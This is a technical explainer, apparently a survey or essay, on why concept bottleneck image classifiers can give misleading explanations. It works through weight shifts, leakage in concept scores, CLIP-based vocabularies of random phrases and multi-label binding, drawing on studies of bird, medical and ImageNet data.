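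Even the sign of the contrast can change. In a collection of mostly yellow birds, the mean might be 0.95. This bird would then be slightly less yellow than average, and the contrast would be +0.05 in favour of the goldfinch. Both results are right, because the yellow helps the warbler when this bird is compared with one that has no yellow, while the slight lack of yellow helps the goldfinch when it is compared with the average bird in that collection.

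In many models, a concept score of 0 has no obvious meaning. A CLIP score of 0 doesn't mean the concept is absent, and in the joint models of Koh and colleagues, a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. In a model with centred scores, setting a concept to 0 gives it its average value, which may not be what the user intended. An explanation therefore needs to state what a score of 0 represents.

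### Concepts that rise and fall together

In the earlier case, "yellow breast" always has the same score as "yellow body", so weight can move between them without changing any logit. Together, the two concepts favour the warbler over the goldfinch by 0.9, which is a contrast of −0.9. The layer could put all of this on the body, or −0.45 on each concept. It could also put +1.8 on the body and −2.7 on the breast, so that a yellow body seems to favour the goldfinch. Unlike the softmax shift, moving weight between the concepts can change their individual contrasts, because the amount moved can differ for each label, but their combined contrast stays fixed.

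A penalty excludes the last version, which uses larger weights than it needs, but the type of penalty then determines the explanation. The L2 penalty splits the weight evenly, whereas the L1 penalty, as Friedman and colleagues explain, tends to put it all on one concept. A reader might conclude from the L2 model that yellow is spread over several minor cues, and from the L1 model that only the breast matters, but both conclusions would reflect the choice of penalty rather than anything about birds.

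Exact duplicates are rare, but in models that use CLIP, different weights can also give exactly the same logits whenever there are more concepts than entries in the image vector. Each score is a weighted sum of those entries, so the scores can't all vary independently. With 10,000 phrases and 768 entries, there are at least 10,000 − 768 = 9,232 independent ways to change a label's weights without changing its logit for any image. Gong and colleagues remove this ambiguity by discarding phrases whose vectors are combinations of others. Almost any vocabulary still has concepts whose scores are nearly interchangeable, and a small change in the training can then move weight from one to another with almost no loss of accuracy.

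### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out to find how different the explanations can become. The "Rashomon set" is the set of models that perform about equally well. Formally, it contains every pair of functions f and g that satisfies

loss(f, g) ≤ loss(reference model) + ε

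on images held out from training. The loss here is the share of wrong labels plus the share of wrong concepts. Feng and colleagues set ε to 0.03, which allows a difference of roughly 1.5 percentage points in each.

Feng and colleagues trained ten models together on top of one frozen image network. Each model has its own concept scores, linear layer and small set of adjustments to the network. The training rewards accurate labels and concepts, and penalises models for giving similar concept scores to the same image. Feng and colleagues then listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the different concepts across all the lists. If all ten lists were the same, the count would be 10.

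| Dataset | Ordinary training from different random starts | Training for different scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (CUB) | 51 | 63 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| Skin lesions | 36 | 57 |

The first column of numbers is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain a label, because nobody tried to make those models differ. They started from different random numbers, and their top tens on the birds still included 51 different concepts.

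For the label "beaver", one of the ten diverse models relied mostly on traits that beavers lack, including flying and stripes. Another combined chewing teeth and small size with the absence of a desert. A third depended mainly on the absence of hands. All the concept scores in these examples were correct, so inaccurate scores can't explain the disagreement. Each model's list of traits describes that model accurately, but the lists don't establish which traits are needed to recognise a beaver. Somebody with only one of the models couldn't know that the others existed.

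The disagreement can be useful. Feng and colleagues looked at the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, two species that models often confuse. Ten ordinarily trained models combined identified 88.7% of the buntings and 72.7% of the grosbeaks, while the ten diverse models combined identified 92.0% and 81.3%. The diverse models evidently used features of the two birds that the others had neglected. On face photographs, ten models had similar accuracy, but the gap between groups of people in how often a model recognised a true case ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. A user could therefore pick a fairer model without giving up accuracy. But a company could also pick the model whose explanations look most respectable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance, or reporting all the models alongside the chosen one.

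### Explaining one label against another

A label's own bars can change while every prediction of a softmax model stays the same, so it is better to ask why the model chose one label over another. Contrasts between labels answer that question, which is often what people want to know anyway, particularly when the model has confused two similar things.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply the idea to ten unnamed concepts per label, extracted from an ordinary ImageNet network. They attribute the difference between two logits to those concepts by adding up each concept's effect as it moves along a path from zero to its actual value. When only a linear layer follows the concepts, this gives the contrast (w_jk − w_lk) s_k.

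Their main example is the beagle and the English foxhound. One of the beagle's concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for recognising beagles in general but did little to separate them from foxhounds, presumably because it responds to features that hounds share. When Visser and colleagues compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts favoured the beagle. They also tested 202 pairs of labels by deleting the two concepts with the largest contrasts. This changed the difference between the logits more than deleting two random concepts did. It also had a larger effect than deleting the concepts with the greatest general importance, mainly when the deleted concepts favoured the rival label.

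They then split each contrast into its effects on the two logits, to separate evidence shared by both labels from evidence that raises one and lowers the other. The softmax shift undermines this step. In the three-bird model, yellow raises both the goldfinch's and the warbler's logit, so it looks like shared evidence. Subtracting 2.5 from every yellow weight leaves the predictions identical, but yellow now lowers one logit by 0.45 and raises the other by 0.45, so it looks like a direct contrast. The predictions depend only on the difference of −0.9 between the two effects, and how that difference is divided between the logits depends on the version of the weights.

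### Differential diagnosis with DDxBasis

In a differential diagnosis, doctors look for the few findings that separate a disease from its alternatives. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) build a medical image classifier that uses shared scores and explains its answers in the same way.

The model starts from a frozen image network with 12 layers. At each layer, 12 detectors compete for the patches of the image, and each learns to respond to a certain kind of region. This gives 144 concepts, which the model learns without annotations and which have no names at first. Each concept u has a score g_u between 0 and 1 for how clearly its pattern is present, and a weight W_uj for each diagnosis j. The weights can't be negative, so a concept can count against one diagnosis only by adding more to the others. The logit for each diagnosis is the sum of weight times score over all concepts, plus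 a constant.

A list of 144 overlapping concepts is too long to read, so Huang and colleagues sort the concepts into four to six "axes". Each axis has two ends, and the concepts at one end favour different diagnoses from those at the other. Training decides which share π_ua of concept u belongs to axis a, and the shares of each concept add up to 1. For the predicted diagnosis j and a rival l, the margin of axis a is

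Σ_u π_ua g_u (W_uj − W_ul).

This is a sum of contrasts. Since the shares add up to 1, the margins of all the axes add up to the difference between the two logits, apart from the constants. Contrasts add up exactly this way in any linear layer. Only the grouping is new, and it makes the sum short enough to read.

Huang and colleagues tested the model on five collections of medical images. Accuracy in the table is the average across diagnoses, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. For the chest x-rays, which can show several findings at once, the table instead gives a ranking score, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The last two columns show how many axes or concepts are needed to cover 80% of the evidence favouring the predicted diagnosis.

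| Images | DDxBasis | Linear classifier on the last layer | Label-free model | Axes per decision | Concepts per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 65.5 | 2.0 | 26 |
| Stained blood cells | 99.4 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 1.7 | 21 |
| Unstained white blood cells | 78.6 | 62.5 | 47.0 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Bone-marrow cells | 80.6 | 59.4 | 50.6 | 2.7 | 27 |
| Chest x-rays | 81.3 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 1.0 | 15 |

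The accuracy comes from the 144 detectors and from using all 12 layers. Sorting the concepts into axes doesn't change any logit, so it doesn't affect accuracy. The label-free model also started from a different image network, so that comparison is less direct.

Grouping does help with concepts that rise and fall together. In one test, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and on 5% of the other lesions. On test images where the dot appeared on the other lesions instead, the model lost 25.1 percentage points of accuracy. Its response to the dot was spread over 12 concepts, which differed each time they trained the model. But one end of a single axis accounted for 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. Removing that axis raised accuracy on the misleading images from 58.1% to 78.0%, while removing the best of the other axes lowered it by 1.2 points.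 When the dot was less reliable, appearing on 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the other lesions, the gain was smaller, from 75.3% to 80.5%.

They also found a clue they hadn't planted. One axis for the chest x-rays tracked whether the beam had passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back. Hospitals often take front-to-back x-rays at the bedside, so those patients tend to be sicker. The model ranked cases well when the view fitted the diagnosis (0.88, where 1 is perfect) and much worse when it didn't (0.66).

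The axes also matched across three training runs more closely than the results of Feng and colleagues would suggest, but Huang and colleagues had trained the three sets of axes together and rewarded them for agreeing. With that reward, even the worst-matching axis had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. Without it, the median axis still had a correlation of 0.84, but the worst had only 0.19. The high correlations therefore show that three models can share one set of axes, but not that it is the only set that fits the images.

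In one test, researchers replaced the value of the most misleading axis in each image with that axis's average evidence for the true diagnosis. Accuracy on held-out skin lesions rose from 82.3% to 94.8%, about the same gain as correcting 12 to 24 separate concepts. This gain is an upper limit because choosing the axis and its new value requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

### What contrasts don't repair

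Adding the same amount to a concept's weight for every label doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and a contrast between two labels cancels that amount. It also separates support for a label from preference over a rival. But the contrast is still a fixed multiple of the shared score, so the proportions between labels stay the same in every image. For yellow, the contrast between goldfinch and warbler is −1 times the yellow score in every photograph, however different the yellows look. The contrast also depends on the score's zero point, and weight can still shift between correlated concepts unless someone groups them.

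A concept's contrast depends on which rival label is chosen. For the goldfinch, yellow's contrast is +3.6 against the cardinal but −0.9 against the warbler. In a model of 200 species, each prediction has 199 possible comparisons. The runner-up is usually a sensible choice, but no single comparison explains why the label beat all the others.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that comparing every label with the same rival can mislead. They modelled nearly four million births in the United States in 2011, with "alive" as one label and 11 causes of death as the others. The usual plot of such a model compares every cause with "alive". In that plot, all 11 curves fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams, as if low weight increased every risk in much the same way. A medical expert asked why the risks didn't differ more by cause. Zhang, Tan and colleagues then shifted the curves so that each rises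 where the probability of its own label rises on average. The new plot showed that the smallest babies are less likely to die in accidents, and that the risk from congenital malformations peaks at about 1,500 grams.

One can do something similar for a single photograph by averaging the weight differences over all labels, with each label's probability as its share:

w_jk − Σ_l p_l w_lk.

This is the rate at which the logarithm of label j's probability changes as concept k's score rises. Softmax shifts don't affect it, and it doesn't require choosing another label for comparison. For yellow and the goldfinch, it is +0.05 in the original photograph, where the model gives the warbler almost no probability. After the user sets "black wings" to 0, the warbler's probability becomes substantial and the rate is −0.14, so raising the yellow score then lowers the goldfinch's probability. The rate describes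 only small changes from the current scores, and unlike contrasts, these values don't add up to the prediction.

All of these calculations assume that each score measures the concept it is named after. If the "yellow body" score responds to sunlight or to the shape of a finch, the contrast will be arithmetically correct but will credit the wrong concept. And if the photograph shows a goldfinch next to a warbler, both labels are true, so it is a mistake to ask why one was chosen over the other.

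## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

A contribution list might show that "curved beak" added 2 to a species' logit. This explains the prediction only if the "curved beak" score depends on the beak. The network might instead recognise the species from the whole bird and give "curved beak" its usual value for that species. The explanation would then be circular, because the model would have identified the species before it scored the beak.

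Information about the label can get into a concept score in several ways. A graded score, such as 0.93, can carry more information than a yes or no. Joint training rewards any score that helps to predict the label. Class-level annotation gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, so a network can predict them by recognising the species. And most networks compute each score from the whole image, so the beak score can depend on parts of the image other than the beak.

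### What graded scores can carry

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with handwritten digits. The researchers removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to score the remaining digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. It should have done no better than guessing, which gives 50%, but it was right 69% of the time.

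This works because the score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 might get 0.02 and a 0 might get 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the difference between them still carries information about the picture. In the experiment, both concept scores followed the direction in which the digit pictures vary most, and that direction alone can distinguish odd from even 86% of the time. The first network never received the odd and even labels, so training the concepts separately doesn't prevent leakage.

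Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They built artificial data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two were true. A network that received the true values of only two concepts got a ranking score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts got 0.999, because its graded scores also carried information about the third. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept didn't reliably help, since the unit sometimes encoded the other two concepts instead. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't solve the problem either, because two numbers can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as x and x² do when x is equally likely to be positive or negative.

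Joint training makes matters worse. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. These two concepts can't separate the animals, but a jointly trained network can learn to give cats a slightly higher score for fur and dogs a slightly higher score for tail. Suppose that the weights for "cat" are 40 for fur and −40 for tail, and that the weights for "dog" are the reverse:

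| Picture | Fur score | Tail score | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | +2 | −2 | 98% |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −2 | +2 | 2% |
| Dog, with fur corrected to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | +2 | −2 | 98% |

The bar chart for the cat picture would show +38 for fur and −36 for tail, as if a tail were strong evidence against being a cat. The last row shows an intervention in which a user sees that the dog has fur and correctly raises the fur score to 1, which changes the model's answer to "cat".

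### Yes-or-no scores

One obvious remedy is to let the label function receive only yes or no for each concept. Havasi and colleagues built such a model. It draws a yes or no for every concept according to the predicted probabilities, predicts the label, and averages the result over 200 draws. In a second version, the network decides the concepts one after another and takes the earlier answers into account, so it can learn that an animal with scales won't also have fur. These are the results on the birds, where λ is the weight of the concept errors in joint training:

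| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Graded scores, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Graded scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Graded scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model almost never got the full list of concepts right but still identified 82% of the birds. Correcting its concept scores made its predictions worse, while correcting those of both yes-or-no models improved theirs. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the yes-or-no models had a two-layer label network instead of a linear one and trained for longer. Longer training may also explain why the plain yes-or-no model got more concepts right than the independent graded model, since both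 learned the concepts the same way.

The first column shows another problem. Most of these models got all 112 concepts right in about half of the photographs or more, whereas unrelated errors would allow that in only about 2%, as calculated earlier. The errors evidently cluster in the same photographs, as one would expect if the network recognises a species and fills in that species' list. In the last row, the two accuracies are almost equal. Each species has its own list of class-level values, so a complete and correct list of yes-or-no answers identifies the species. Yes-or-no scores therefore remove the information hidden in the decimals but not the information that class-level annotation puts into the concepts.

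### Measuring leakage

Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. The true value of "fur" is always yes, so it gives 0 bits of information about the label. But if the fur score is 0.95 for every cat and 0.90 for every dog, the score is enough to determine the label, so it gives 1 bit. The leakage is the information from the score minus the information from the true value, which here is 1 bit.

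Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures of this kind. In outline, if c_k is the true value of concept k, s_k its score and y the label, they are

concepts-task leakage = average over k of [I(s_k; y) − I(c_k; y)]

interconcept leakage = average over pairs k, l of [I(s_k; s_l) − I(c_k; c_l)].

The second measure, interconcept leakage, is how much more information the concept scores give about each other than the true concepts give about each other. In the cat and dog example, a fur score of 0.95 always comes with a tail score of 0.90, so interconcept leakage is also 1 bit. Parisini and colleagues found that the two measures strongly predict how a model responds to interventions, and do so better than earlier leakage measures.

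A model can have low values on both measures even if its concepts don't affect the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the measures for four kinds of model, with one training run each. ECBM, the model with almost no leakage, predicts the label from the image instead of from its concept scores, so there is no reason for those scores to carry extra information.

### Concept embedding models

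Some models make room for extra information on purpose. A concept embedding model, a design from 2022, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For concept k, the network computes two vectors from the image, e_k⁺ for "present" and e_k⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p_k that the concept is present. The label function receives the mixture

e_k = p_k e_k⁺ + (1 − p_k) e_k⁻.

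With 112 concepts and 16 entries per vector, the label function receives 1,792 numbers, but a user sees only the 112 probabilities. Correcting a concept means setting p_k to 1 or 0, which selects one of the concept's two vectors. Both vectors come from the image and can contain other information about the bird, which remains after the correction. During training, the model also receives the true values of randomly chosen concepts, which trains the label function to respond to corrections.

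Parisini and colleagues found that these models leak information between concepts, in addition to the label leakage that the design permits. In single runs reported in *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model had roughly twice the leakage of an ordinary bottleneck model on both measures.

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of the label prediction a user could reconstruct from what the model shows. In their audit of the bird dataset, they trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone. For the concept embedding model, they trained another on the hidden vectors:

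| Model | Annotation used in training | Model's own accuracy | From the concept scores | From the hidden vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |
| Concept embedding | Image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

When the concept embedding model learned from image-level annotation, about 15 percentage points of its accuracy came from information that isn't in the scores. The classifier trained on the hidden vectors recovered all 15 points, so the gap isn't due to a weak test. A list of concept probabilities from such a model can't fully explain its predictions, however accurate each probability is.

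### How much bird is in the bird concepts?

The ordinary bottleneck model does fairly well on this test, since most of its accuracy can be recovered from its scores. But a score might also contain information about the species that is unrelated to the concept the score is named after. Most of the audit deals with this possibility.

The class-level values agree with the workers' judgements of individual photographs 82% of the time, or 84% if only the judgements workers were sure of are counted. A model that scored exactly what the workers saw would therefore appear to be about 82% accurate when tested on the class-level values. Both models trained on these values reach about 95%, which requires them to score features typical of the species even when the photograph doesn't show them. High concept accuracy on this benchmark, which usually counts in a model's favour, is thus partly a sign that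 the model recognises the species first.

Saralajew and colleagues then gave several classifiers the workers' judgements of each photograph on the 112 concepts, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. Using all 312 attributes helps somewhat, but Yan and colleagues still got only 47.4%. Bottleneck models usually identify over 70%.

To find out where the difference comes from, the audit restricts how much of the picture each score can depend on. An ordinary network combines information from the whole image. A BagNet computes each feature from one small square patch, and the score for a concept comes from the patch that fits it best. The networks learned only the class-level concepts, not the species. Saralajew and colleagues then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them:

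| Visible patch, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels | Concepts right | Species recoverable from the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much information about the species as the workers' judgements do. Much of the whole-image network's remaining accuracy therefore depends on evidence spread over an area wider than one patch. The two lower rows are harder to interpret because these networks also lose legitimate evidence, as their lower concept accuracy indicates. A 9-pixel patch, for example, is too small to show the shape of a wing.

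Joint training restored some of the species information in the concept scores. When the 33-pixel network also learned to predict the species, the species accuracy achievable from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The length of the image vector can also carry species information. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, but only the angle shows how well the image fits a concept. A longer image vector makes all the positive scores larger. In a separate test on a standard bottleneck model, 99.7% of the variation in the scores came from the lengths. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

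### The head stands in for the tail

Small patches make it possible to check where a score came from. CUB marks the position of the beak, wings, tail and other parts in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found the patch that produced each concept score in the 33-pixel network and checked whether it lay close to the right part, within a distance of 15% of the diagonal of a box around the bird:

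| Part named by the concept | Class-level annotation | Image-level annotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

With class-level annotation, the scores for wings, bodies and tails came mostly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same concept values, and the head is highly distinctive of the species, so the head predicts the annotated tail colour even when the tail is out of view. Image-level annotation weakened this shortcut because the values vary between photographs of the same species. But scores for tails and legs still rarely came from those parts of the image, possibly because they are small and near the edge of the bird.

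The audit also includes an occlusion test, which works on any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drop from blurring a random area. In the 33-pixel network, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score dropped by 0.44 on average, 0.36 more than for a random area. Most of this drop came from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.76 when they blurred the head. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

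In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the blurring lowered the score by an average of 0.03, only 0.02 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone comparing the concept scores before and after would see almost no difference and couldn't tell why the prediction had changed.

Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as an upper limit. One crowdworker judged each photograph, and a network may detect that a belly is slightly yellow where the worker could only answer yes or no. Replacing the network to shrink the patches may have changed more than the patch size. The concept embedding model used a different network and differently cropped images from the BagNet, so the drops in their scores aren't directly comparable. The audit covers only one dataset and didn't test interventions. Its main result is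 still well supported, because the accuracy tests, the patch locations and the blurring all suggest that networks trained on class-level annotation learn to score the species under the names of its features.

### Why random words can classify birds

In models that use CLIP, the names can be meaningless and the accuracy still high. This follows from the linear layer. Let v be the image vector and t_k the vector for phrase k, so that the concept score is s_k = v · t_k. The logit of label j is then

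z_j = Σ_k w_jk (v · t_k) + b_j

= v · (Σ_k w_jk t_k) + b_j.

The sum in brackets is a single vector that doesn't depend on the image. An ordinary linear classifier, with no concepts at all, computes z_j = v · u_j + b_j, where u_j is the vector it has learned for label j. The concept model can copy it exactly if it can find weights for which

Σ_k w_jk t_k = u_j.

In CLIP ViT-B/32, each vector has 512 entries, so this is a set of 512 equations for each label. If there are 512 phrases and none of their vectors is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution, whatever the phrases mean. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this, because the weights and constants can undo the rescaling.

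An example with two entries shows how it works. Yan and colleagues made phrases from random English words, including "boy champagne" and "allied whose acrobat". Suppose their vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and a good classifier for goldfinches has the vector (1, 2). The weights 2.5 and −0.5 reproduce it:

2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1, 2).

For a photograph with the image vector (3, 4), the two phrases score 5 and 3. The goldfinch's logit is 2.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 11, the same as the ordinary classifier's 1 × 3 + 2 × 4. The bar chart would show +12.5 for "boy champagne" and −1.5 for "allied whose acrobat". Renaming the first phrase "yellow body" but keeping its vector would make the chart look convincing and leave the accuracy unchanged.

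Yan and colleagues found that 512 random phrases classified the birds as well as 512 phrases from GPT-3. With 256 phrases, the random ones still did nearly as well, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply. Weighted sums of 64 vectors can reach only a small part of a 512-dimensional space, so the choice of phrases then matters. The researchers also tried phrases that name wing colours, such as "orange wings". These did worse than random phrases in large numbers, because their vectors are too similar to span the space, but better in small numbers, because they describe something relevant.

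The same thing happens when a model learns its own linear concept layer, as the label-free model does, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* trained such models on a 100-label version of ImageNet. The models reached over 85% accuracy whether the concepts were named with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law.

As a remedy, it proposes making the concept layer non-linear by putting a step that replaces negative numbers with zero between two linear layers. With this change, using meaningless words instead of sensible concepts lowered accuracy from 85.5% to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. A non-linear layer makes accuracy depend more on the vocabulary, but good accuracy still doesn't show that the names are right.

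*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead divides the classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. A random vocabulary would then need about 512 phrases per decision to copy the linear classifier. For a tree with 50 decisions, that makes 25,600 phrases instead of 512, so a vocabulary of ordinary size can't copy the classifier through size alone.

### When leakage is useful

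*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage is bound to be inaccurate. If the list leaves out scales, for example, a classifier may be unable to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga, lead author of the 2022 paper on concept embedding models, calls leakage "benign" if the extra information covers what the named concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the model that a user changes when correcting a concept.

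To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It measures the label error after every named concept has received its annotated value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts set to c), y).

The label function therefore has to make good use of the true concept values, and the extra information is most useful where it adds something to them. The main test uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model has these 22 scores and 500 unnamed numbers that can carry anything. The comparison model has the 22 scores alone, with independent training:

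| | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers | 22 concepts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Ranking score for the concepts | 93.7 | 93.9 |

The leaky model also responded well to corrections, which it hadn't done without the extra loss term. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the leaky model with those in the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the extra loss term, only 2 were the same. Both models therefore use the named concepts in much the same way, so it makes little sense to call only one of them interpretable.

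This is a good argument for the leaky model as a classifier, and it shows that leakage doesn't have to spoil interventions, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. The additional 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from something other than the 22 named concepts. The comparison counts only the five largest weights, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can explain its predictions only in part, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is true as long as the reader can see how much is missing. Here the unnamed numbers are separate, so a bar chart could show their total contribution as one bar, which would be impossible if the extra information were inside the score for "yellow body".

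*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that controlled leakage about the label can be useful when concepts are missing, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. Saralajew and colleagues also accept that some leakage is beneficial, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### Keeping only what the name says

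A stricter approach is to remove everything from a score except information about its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training makes each score sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information about its concept, but not minimal, because it can also contain other information. Its minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty when a score varies between images with the same value for that concept. Ideally, all birds with a curved beak would then get the same beak score, whatever their species. In the cat and dog example, both animals would get the same fur score, so the model could no longer use it to tell them apart.

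This gives up some legitimate detail, since a bright yellow bird and a pale yellow one would also get the same score. Class-level annotation also undermines minimal scores, just as it undermines yes-or-no scores. If "forked tail" has the same value in every photograph of a species, a score that matches the annotation perfectly is minimal by this definition, even if the network computes it from the head. Havasi and colleagues' side channel instead puts the missing information into separate unnamed yes-or-no units. A user can include these units for better accuracy, or average over them to get a prediction based on the named concepts alone.

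### What leakage does to the explanation of one label

If the goldfinch's bar for "yellow body" is +1.8, some of that may reflect the shape of the head or the species as a whole, rather than the color yellow, because of leakage. The linear layer multiplies the whole concept score by one weight, so the chart can't show these parts separately.

The problem is worst for labels that look alike, which are also the ones people most often need explained. If photographs of two species have the same true concept values, accurate yes-or-no scores give both photographs identical logits, so the model can't tell the species apart. A model that does tell them apart must be using something the concept values don't express, but the contrasts will still attribute the whole difference to named concepts, as they did with the cat's fur and the dog's tail.

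Sharing scores between labels stops the network from computing a separate "yellow body" score for each species, but the 112 shared scores together can still indicate which species the bird is. A classifier can recover the species from these scores about 70% of the time, compared with only about 37% from the concepts that workers actually saw.

Evidence that a feature counted for a label must therefore cover the score as well as the weight. A simple test is to blur the feature. If the score for "forked tail" stays the same when the tail is blurred, the score measures something else. A drop is less conclusive. If blurring the head lowers the score for "curved beak", the score may depend on the curve of the beak or on the colour and pattern of the head around it.

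## What happens when several labels are true of one picture?

Suppose a photograph shows a tiger standing next to a horse, and the model should list every animal in it. Take an invented zebra label with a weight of 5 for "striped", 5 for "horse-shaped", 0 for "cat-shaped" and a constant of −7. The sigmoid turns its logit into a probability:

| Photograph | Striped | Horse-shaped | Cat-shaped | Zebra logit | Probability of "zebra" |
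| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +2 | 88% |
| Horse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2 | 12% |
| Tiger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2 | 12% |
| Tiger and horse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +2 | 88% |
| Lion and zebra | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +2 | 88% |

In the fourth photograph, the model wrongly predicts "zebra", with bars of +4.5 each for "striped" and "horse-shaped". Both concept scores are correct because the picture contains stripes and a horse shape, so this isn't leakage and a user has no wrong score to correct. Setting "striped" to 0 would remove the zebra prediction, but it would also lower the score for "tiger".

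A whole-image score records that a property occurs somewhere in the picture, but not which object has it. A negative weight for "cat-shaped" would lower the zebra's probability in the fourth photograph, but it would do the same in the fifth, which contains a zebra. Changing the weights or using a multi-layer label function can't separate the two photographs, because their scores are identical. A designer could add "striped horse" to the vocabulary, but that is little more than another name for a zebra.

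### Does CLIP tie properties to objects?

Real CLIP scores are less tidy than these, and the image vector might still depend on which animal has the stripes. Linking a property to its object is called "binding". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested binding in CLIP using computer-generated pictures of two objects. They gave CLIP a picture and two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three datasets, the correct caption got the higher similarity 50%, 51% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

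They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone, for example to identify the colour of the cube. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on combinations of object and property that were left out of training. Probes on the text vectors did at least as well. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders that recognised every property without tying it to an object, and probes on those image vectors were right only 66% of the time. CLIP's image and text vectors therefore both contain information about which property belongs to which object, but comparing one with the other loses it. A linear transformation of the text vectors, trained with swapped captions, made the comparison more accurate.

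A concept score in a CLIP-based model is this kind of comparison, so even the phrase "striped horse" would probably score about the same for both of the two-animal photographs. The label layer might still get the answer right, because with enough phrases it can reproduce any linear classifier of the image vector, as the previous section showed, including a probe for striped horses. But its bar chart would then show contributions from a mixture of phrases, none of which describes the actual reason.

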